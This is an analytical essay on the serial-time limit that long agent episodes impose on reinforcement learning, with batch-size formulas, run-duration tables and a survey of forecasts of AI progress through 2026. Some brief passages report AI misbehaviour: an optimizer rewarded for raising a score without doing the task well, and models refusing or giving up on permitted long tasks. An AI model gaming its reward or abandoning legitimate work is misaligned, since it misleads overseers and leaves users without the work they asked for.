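|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 59% | 94% | over 99% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 15% | 65% | 99% |
| 885,000 | 1 | 3% | 21% | 93% |
| 885,000 | 8 | under 1% | 3% | 62% |

A developer who gives a whole site to one run is therefore probably limited by time, provided B_crit is not far above what Tencent measured. In the middle column, time remains the limit for synchronous training until B_crit exceeds 240,000, about fifteen times Tencent's value. If B_crit grows in full proportion to length, hardware is the limit again, except under the most generous estimate of M. This is a serious possibility, because gradient noise grew with response length in the experiments by He and colleagues, though stronger learning signals in long tasks could offset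 some of the growth.

Most developers have far less hardware. The Alibaba run that Gao and colleagues describe used more than 3,000 GPUs, about five sixths of them to generate episodes. If each of those generating episodes handled 1.4 agents, as an H200 does in the benchmark, about 3,500 episodes would run at once. With Tencent's B_crit, only 18% of a synchronous run's duration would be serial time, so more GPUs would shorten the run a great deal.

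A developer can estimate B_crit from two trial runs. In *Two Clocks*, Li and colleagues derive a formula for the case where one run uses batches of b episodes and the other uses batches eight times as large. If the second run needs R times as many episodes to reach the same score,

B_crit = (8 − R) × b / (R − 1)

For example, if batches of 4,096 need 50% more episodes than batches of 512, B_crit is about 6,700. This value applies only to the trial's learning rate. Their estimates of B_crit fell from about 9,300 to 1,900 as the learning rate rose tenfold, which would move the crossover at L = 8 from about 74,000 episodes to 15,000.

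Long episodes make the trial itself slow. Under the invented constants, a synchronous run with batches of 512 needs 981 updates, or 327 days. The developer would have to stop at an easier target or test on shorter tasks and extrapolate. As Epoch AI points out, tasks that take weeks also slow research on training methods, because each experiment has to finish before its results can guide the next.

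### Spending spare chips on speed

A developer with more hardware than the crossover requires can use the extra to speed up each episode by running fewer episodes on each chip, so t falls along with M. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark of short exchanges, a tenfold gain in speed cut total output by a factor of about 30, which reduces the number of episodes running at once by a factor of about 300.

Between the two ends of that range, suppose that M falls with the 2.45th power of speed, which fits both measurements. If the system generates text v times as fast, the duration becomes

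T = t × K_min × (1 / (v × L) + v^1.45 × B_crit / M)

Here t and M are the values at the original speed. The run is shortest when the number of episodes running at once has fallen to about 1.45 × L × B_crit, just above the crossover.

With the whole-site estimate of 240,000 episodes at 30 tokens a second, L = 1 and B_crit = 2,000, the run lasts 67 days. The best speed is roughly 180 tokens a second, about six times higher. At that speed, only 2,900 episodes run at once, each lasting about 80 minutes, and the run takes 19 days. Adding chips without changing the speed would have saved almost no time.

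This result extrapolates from short exchanges to contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where the tradeoff may be different. It also assumes that the agent generates tokens for the whole episode. If half of each eight-hour episode is spent waiting for tools, a synchronous run with K_min = 200 takes at least 33 days, however fast the model generates tokens.

The best training method can also depend on which side of the crossover a run is on. A value model, or critic, reduces gradient noise, but *To Critic Or Not To Critic* warns that errors in the critic's predictions can point the updates in the wrong direction, which larger batches do not correct. In the formula, a critic lowers B_crit but can raise K_min.

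Suppose a critic halves B_crit and raises K_min by 20%. It would shorten the synchronous run in the first table from 200 to 160 days with 1,000 episodes running at once, but lengthen it from 68 to 81 days with 100,000. The paper tested agents on command-line tasks with at most 65,536 tokens and 2,048 episodes per batch, so it does not show how large either effect would be in an eight-hour task.

### Ord's argument about training steps

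*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, describes how long episodes make reinforcement learning use computing power inefficiently. An episode scored only as a success or a failure provides at most one bit of information, and Ord estimates that tasks at the limit of a leading model's ability take more than a million output tokens. Pre-training provides perhaps three bits per token late in training, so reinforcement learning on such tasks would offer only about a millionth as much information per unit of computing power. Scores for partial success would raise the amount, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

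More chips can make up for this shortage by running more episodes in the same time. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who worries that models will learn slowly from month-long projects if each one yields only one bit. With 100,000 projects running at once, the trainer could receive up to 100,000 bits a month. But after using them to update the policy, it would still have to wait another month for the updated policy's results.

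Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares OpenAI's reasoning models and finds that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute brings about the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Ord has suggested that growing episodes could explain part of the poor return. The compute for a run is proportional to the number of training steps multiplied by the length of an episode. If length grows in line with the number of steps, then

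compute ∝ steps × steps, so steps ∝ √compute

and 100 times the compute buys only 10 times the steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then brings half the gain it would bring with episodes of constant length. More generally, if length grows as the kth power of the number of steps, the gain is 1 / (k + 1) as large.

Ord was unsure of the explanation because it rests on large assumptions. The trend it is meant to explain is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but says that the data on reinforcement learning are too thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

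The argument concerns a compute budget. A developer with enough money can pay for the extra steps, but finding time to run them is harder. The table starts from a hypothetical run of 300 updates with five-minute episodes. It uses Ord's assumption, a constant batch size and synchronous training. The last row extrapolates to episodes of more than eight hours.

| Compute | Updates | Episode duration | Duration of the run |
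|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| 100 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 104 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 8.3 hours | 28.5 years |

Serial time grows as fast as compute, because when the number of updates grows tenfold, each update also takes ten times as long. A 90-day run would reach about 2,790 updates and 46-minute episodes, using 86 times the original compute. A larger budget could pay for bigger batches or faster generation, but extra copies of the same system would not fit more updates into the 90 days. Asynchronous training with L = 8 would reduce the time in the last row to 3.6 years if stale data did no harm.

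The calculation assumes that the extra updates are necessary. If larger batches can replace most of them, the developer can use the compute in parallel and the run becomes much shorter. Ord's argument concerns how many steps a budget allows, so it gives no value for K_min.

### The latency limit in pre-training

Pre-training also has a serial limit, because its updates must happen one after another. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the largest model a developer could train in three months with unlimited chips. Within each update, the layers have to run in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to compute the gradient. In their simplified model, each layer block needs four matrix multiplications in sequence.

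They estimate that a multiplication and the communication it requires take at least nine microseconds, however many GPUs share the work. The fastest possible update for a model with 100 blocks therefore takes

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such updates fit in three months. With four million tokens per batch, the run processes about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with roughly 430 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, and a larger run would not finish in three months.

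Efficiency falls well before that point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for H100s with ordinary network connections, it starts to drop at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because the chips can't exchange data fast enough. A developer can still go faster by adding chips, at a growing cost per operation. Once latency is the limit, adding chips no longer makes training faster, as in reinforcement learning when M is far above L × B_crit.

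| | Pre-training | Synchronous reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What must run in order | Layers, then updates | Actions, then updates |
| Shortest time per update | 3.6 milliseconds | 8 hours |
| Updates in 90 days | 2.2 billion | 270 |

With eight-hour episodes, an update takes eight million times as long. The largest training run of 2024 could have been about a hundred times larger before efficiency started to fall, and about 200,000 times larger before it reached the latency limit. At that year's rental prices, even a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars. Cost therefore limits pre-training long before latency does, but serial time could already limit reinforcement learning on a large 2026 cluster.

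Larger batches relax the pre-training limit much more reliably. A model's size roughly determines how much text it needs, so doubling the usable batch halves the number of updates. The developer can then train a model twice as large on twice as much text in the same time, using four times the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that if usable batches grow quickly with run size, the limit could rise to 3 × 10³⁶ operations, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

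If B_crit rises only because longer episodes make the gradient noisier, the developer can use more chips, but K_min stays the same and the run still needs as many rounds as before.

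## What the limit implies for forecasts of AI progress

Several forecasters have argued that AI progress will slow as tasks get longer. Long tasks can delay training, evaluation, and the research that leads to the next model. The delays differ in size because each activity needs a different number of runs in sequence. An evaluation needs only one, since all the test tasks can run at the same time. Research needs a series of experiments, because researchers use the results of each one to choose the next. Training needs successive rounds of feedback, possibly hundreds of them.

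The table compares one evaluation, ten successive experiments and 270 synchronous training rounds.

| Length of one run | One evaluation | Ten experiments in sequence | 270 training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 13.5 hours |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 30 hours | 34 days |
| 3 days | 3 days | 30 days | 2.2 years |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 30 weeks | 15.5 years |

The training column is extrapolated from short episodes on the assumption that longer tasks need the same number of rounds. With three-week tasks, a developer could wait for the evaluation, but the training would take too long.

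### Arguments that training will slow down

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, in which he bet against a forecast by two Anthropic researchers that by the end of 2026 an agent could do a person's taxes from start to finish, including chasing invoices by email. One reason was that, in training, an agent would have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had succeeded, which "should slow down progress". He also cited the shortage of training data on computer use and the years it takes to turn simple ideas into working methods. He gave even odds that an agent could handle a small business's taxes by 2028.

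Two-hour episodes are too short for serial time to be much of an obstacle. A 90-day synchronous run has room for 1,080 of these rounds, more than most published agent runs have used. If the agent had to wait a week in each episode for suppliers to answer emails, the run would have room for only twelve rounds. A developer could avoid this wait by training the agent with a second model that simulates the suppliers and replies immediately.

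In a piece for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord quotes Steve Newman's worry about learning one bit per month. Newman was discussing tasks that take much longer than hours. If each project takes a month, a 90-day run has time for only three rounds, however many projects run in parallel.

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects wrote that models generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, while the tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. At 50 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take 33 minutes and 100 million take 23 days. A 90-day run therefore has time for about 3,900 synchronous rounds of 100,000-token episodes, but only three rounds of 100-million-token episodes.

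Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training end to end on tasks whose results take hours or days to arrive, mainly because feedback would be sparse. With one score for millions of tokens, the optimizer can more easily reinforce actions that raise the score without doing the task well. Lambert also pointed out that reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at a problem, often in fast simulators running in parallel, and that harder real-world tasks allow fewer attempts and fewer such simulators. Lambert cited robotics as a warning, since end-to-end reinforcement learning is not the leading method there.

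Interconnects also describes the optimistic case, in which developers could train models on episodes as they arrive, even when the data are old, and spread the work across several data centres. Lambert expected the problems of outdated data and assigning credit over long episodes to be solvable, but doubted that solving them would be enough for tasks such as running scientific experiments.

### Brown on evaluation and research

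Noam Brown of OpenAI has made the best-known argument about wall-clock time, though it mostly concerns evaluation and research. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from June 2025, Brown described models that would think for three hours, then three days, then three weeks. If a model takes three weeks to answer, each evaluation takes at least three weeks. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before they can plan the next. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines" and expected it to matter most in fields such as drug discovery, where a trial of a life-extending drug would take years.

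A year later, in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that the only way to be sure what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months, so a one-month test would take up a third to a half of that interval, and a six-month test would still be running when the next model came out. According to The Information, Brown also told a panel at a machine-learning conference that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

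Slow evaluation need not delay the release of new models, because a developer can release them without knowing their limits, and Brown acknowledged that competition discourages waiting. Forecasters are then working from published results that understate what existing models can do. For example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture. Other people then got the same disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it for possible strategies and steering it towards a promising one. Nobody had tried a general search of this kind, which Brown estimated would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

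The same gap affects safety testing. Most laboratories' safety policies do not specify how long a model should work, or how much it may spend, during tests for dangerous abilities. One partial remedy, which Brown suggested in an interview on No Priors, is to test models up to a fixed budget and extrapolate their performance at larger budgets. This is reasonable because performance tends to rise smoothly with the number of tokens, but Brown said researchers had barely studied it.

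Brown combines these delays to argue against an overnight intelligence explosion, in which a model discovers how to make itself smarter, the smarter model quickly makes a further discovery, and so on. Models reach their best results by working for a long time, so each discovery takes time, and the next cannot begin until the last is finished. If each took a week, only 52 could happen in a year, however many copies of the model ran in parallel.

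Brown added that when AI makes some parts of research a hundred times faster, the remaining parts limit the overall speed. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five of them spent waiting for training runs and evaluations. If everything else became a hundred times faster, the cycle would still take just over five days, so research would go only about twice as fast. Brown expects the slow parts to shrink over time, which would make the acceleration gradual.

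### Ways around long episodes in training

A developer can avoid long episodes if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Checking results, recovering from errors and keeping notes are useful in both two-hour and two-week tasks. If two-hour episodes taught an agent all it needed for two-week tasks, a 90-day run would have 1,080 synchronous rounds instead of six.

Researchers call this effect "horizon generalization". In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with three researchers, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, used the idea to help explain steady progress. The Chinese journalist 张 summarized the conversation in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?").

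Ord's figures for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggest how large the effect could be. Ord put training episodes for early reasoning models at more than 10,000 tokens. In tests by the evaluation organization METR, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, and Ord guessed that it wrote about a million tokens on each. If both estimates are right, o3's runs on these tasks were perhaps a hundred times as long as those training episodes. However, o3 itself may have trained on longer episodes, and Ord notes that laboratories do not usually publish episode lengths.

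Training on short tasks probably transfers only partly to long ones. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* suggests that models do worse on long tasks because developers have probably trained them on fewer of these, which are harder to make and use more computing power.

Another approach is to divide a long task into parts. Lambert thought OpenAI had done something like this with Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources and uses millions of tokens per query. OpenAI said it had trained the agent on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same methods as for its first reasoning model. Lambert took this to mean that training had made the model reliable at the individual steps, and that the rest of its ability came from prompting and longer running times.

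Suppose a developer splits a 40-hour task into twenty two-hour parts, each with its own grader, and trains on all of them at once. A 90-day run then has time for 1,080 rounds instead of 54. The later parts need realistic starting points, so an agent must first work through the whole task, and these starting points become outdated as the policy improves. The agent also never learns whether its opening plan succeeded 38 hours later. Teaching that would require some full-length episodes, which would still be limited to 54 rounds.

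A value model can provide feedback before an episode ends, which lets the trainer keep working while episodes run. Taylor and Taylor (2026), the founders of General Reasoning, recommended this for episodes that last weeks in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*. In their experience, training usually tolerates data up to eight updates old. With week-long episodes, that would allow only about 100 updates in 90 days without a value model, and the GPUs would be idle much of the time.

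The value model still can't be trained on an episode until it finishes, so the policy may learn from mistaken predictions in the meantime. Taylor and Taylor describe this as the tradeoff for keeping the GPUs busy.

Episodes also get shorter as chips and software produce tokens faster and better models need fewer of them. Brown said that GPT-5.4 thought for much longer than GPT-5.5 at maximum settings, and that the cost of finding a result such as the unit distance disproof probably falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model. If writing fewer tokens in sequence accounted for just a tenfold reduction, a month-long task would take three days on the next model. Developers may then move on to harder tasks, which would make episodes longer again.

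Finally, a capable model may need few updates. 张 reports that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in the same conversation as O'Neill that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning before reinforcement learning already brings a model about 80% of the way to its final form. Millidge also addressed the worry that each episode yields only one bit, arguing that a bit recording whether the answer was right is mostly useful signal, while learning from worked examples means matching every token, including many that do not matter.

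A rough guess by Ryan Greenblatt of the research organization Redwood Research supports the same conclusion. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt supposed that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at each hard programming task during training. With sixteen attempts per round, each task would need about 6 to 63 rounds. If every batch included every task, those rounds would take 2 to 21 days with eight-hour episodes. Greenblatt was estimating costs, though, and did not claim that so few rounds would be enough.

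In a reply to Patel's 2025 post, Greenblatt said that models lag behind people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each experience (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Progress on either would ease the time limit, because an agent that can judge its work halfway through gets feedback sooner, and one that learns more from each result needs fewer rounds. Greenblatt also expected companies to make up for weak learning with many training environments and a lot of computing power, though that would help only where attempts can run in parallel.

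### What happened by late 2026

Models did learn to work for a long time. In June 2026, Brown said that GPT-5.5 and other models could work productively for weeks on some benchmarks with suitable supporting software, and that users had given agents goals that took more than a week to finish. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had found that models were still improving after 100 million tokens. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cited an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

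In 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI progress had not slowed, as one of four questions in his podcast's essay competition, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. The blog 12 Grams of Carbon summarized the reasoning behind the question, which now involved agents working for many days before anyone could judge the result.

In November, Patel went further and forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, which Patel regards as a preview of AI research because both have many well-defined problems with checkable answers. Patel also cited METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

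These events count against a strong version of the 2025 argument, which held that models could work for days only after extensive training on days-long episodes. A 90-day training run can fit 24 synchronous rounds of 88-hour episodes, or 12 rounds of week-long ones. Asynchronous training would allow more updates but not more successive rounds of feedback. Because developers release new models every two or three months, training on complete episodes of this length can hardly have been the main source of the models' ability to work for that long. Most of that ability probably came from training on shorter episodes, so developers have so far avoided much of the limit.

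The leading laboratories may also not have reached the limit yet. Most of the durations that companies have published are in minutes or hours. Alibaba's longest training iteration for its coding model took 1.5 hours, and MiniMax described agent tasks that last from seconds to hours. According to 张, O'Neill said that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. A 90-day run would hold 432 such cycles. These figures don't include the typical episode length at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they don't show how close the leading laboratories are to the limit.

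Arguing that the limit never applied would be harder. Progress has been fastest where a short attempt shows whether a method works, and slower on some skills that take a long time to judge. Brown found that models still had poor research taste (the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing). GPT-5.5 could make Brown's poker algorithms far faster but could not invent a better one, even with a lot of time. Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not replace a video editor, who learns an employer's preferences over months.

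In General Reasoning's KellyBench, another example, agents use historical data to build models for betting on a season of English football. Every leading AI model that Taylor and Taylor reported on lost money on average. The founders blame the industry's focus on coding and on tasks with clear instructions, and a lack of realistic long tasks. Those causes could explain the losses without any shortage of time. A simulator can also replay a season much faster than it happened, so a task that covers a year doesn't need year-long episodes.

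Longer episodes could have slowed AI progress even though the overall trend stayed steady, because other improvements could have offset the slowdown. Redwood Research describes the trend as the sum of many hard-won advances, without which progress would have slowed. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke adds that companies may have gained a great deal by fixing serious bugs in their training software, and that people are poor judges of how fast models are improving once the models are about as capable as the people judging them.

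Goedecke also suspects that agents improved in late 2025 partly because training on longer tasks made them less likely to give up. In one experiment, models refused to write out hundreds of moves in a puzzle, although they could easily have written a program to do it. If many failures on long tasks happen because agents give up, a fairly small change in behaviour could considerably extend how long they can work, without hundreds of rounds of week-long episodes.

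### Short and long forecasts

Patel's November forecast and Brown's argument against an overnight explosion are compatible. Patel expects AI researchers to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, which means three model generations at about four months each. A 90-day training run followed by a 30-day evaluation takes four months, so three generations would just fit if the research for each took place while the previous one was training. With week-long episodes, however, each run would have only twelve synchronous rounds, and the schedule would depend on the shortcuts described above.

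AI research could also be slower to check than mathematics. A computer can often verify a proof quickly, but researchers may have to train a model for days or weeks to tell whether a new training method works. Small experiments are faster, and many can run at once, but some of their results change at larger scale.

The researchers in Patel's September conversation thought a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity was plausible within two years. The whole research cycle could become ten times faster only if waiting time that AI cannot shorten makes up no more than a tenth of its present length. The researchers also expected new models to arrive every week, then every day and eventually every hour. At one model a day, about thirty newer versions would come out before a month-long evaluation finished, so developers would have to rely on short tests and projections.

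The limit matters most for the shortest forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. A single year has time for 1,095 successive eight-hour rounds or 52 week-long ones. The thirteen years from 2027 to 2040 have time for more than 14,000 eight-hour rounds or nearly 700 week-long ones, enough for several long training runs in sequence.

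Lambert (2026) remained doubtful for other reasons in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert predicted that models would be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. This would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert did not expect it to change the nature of the models much.
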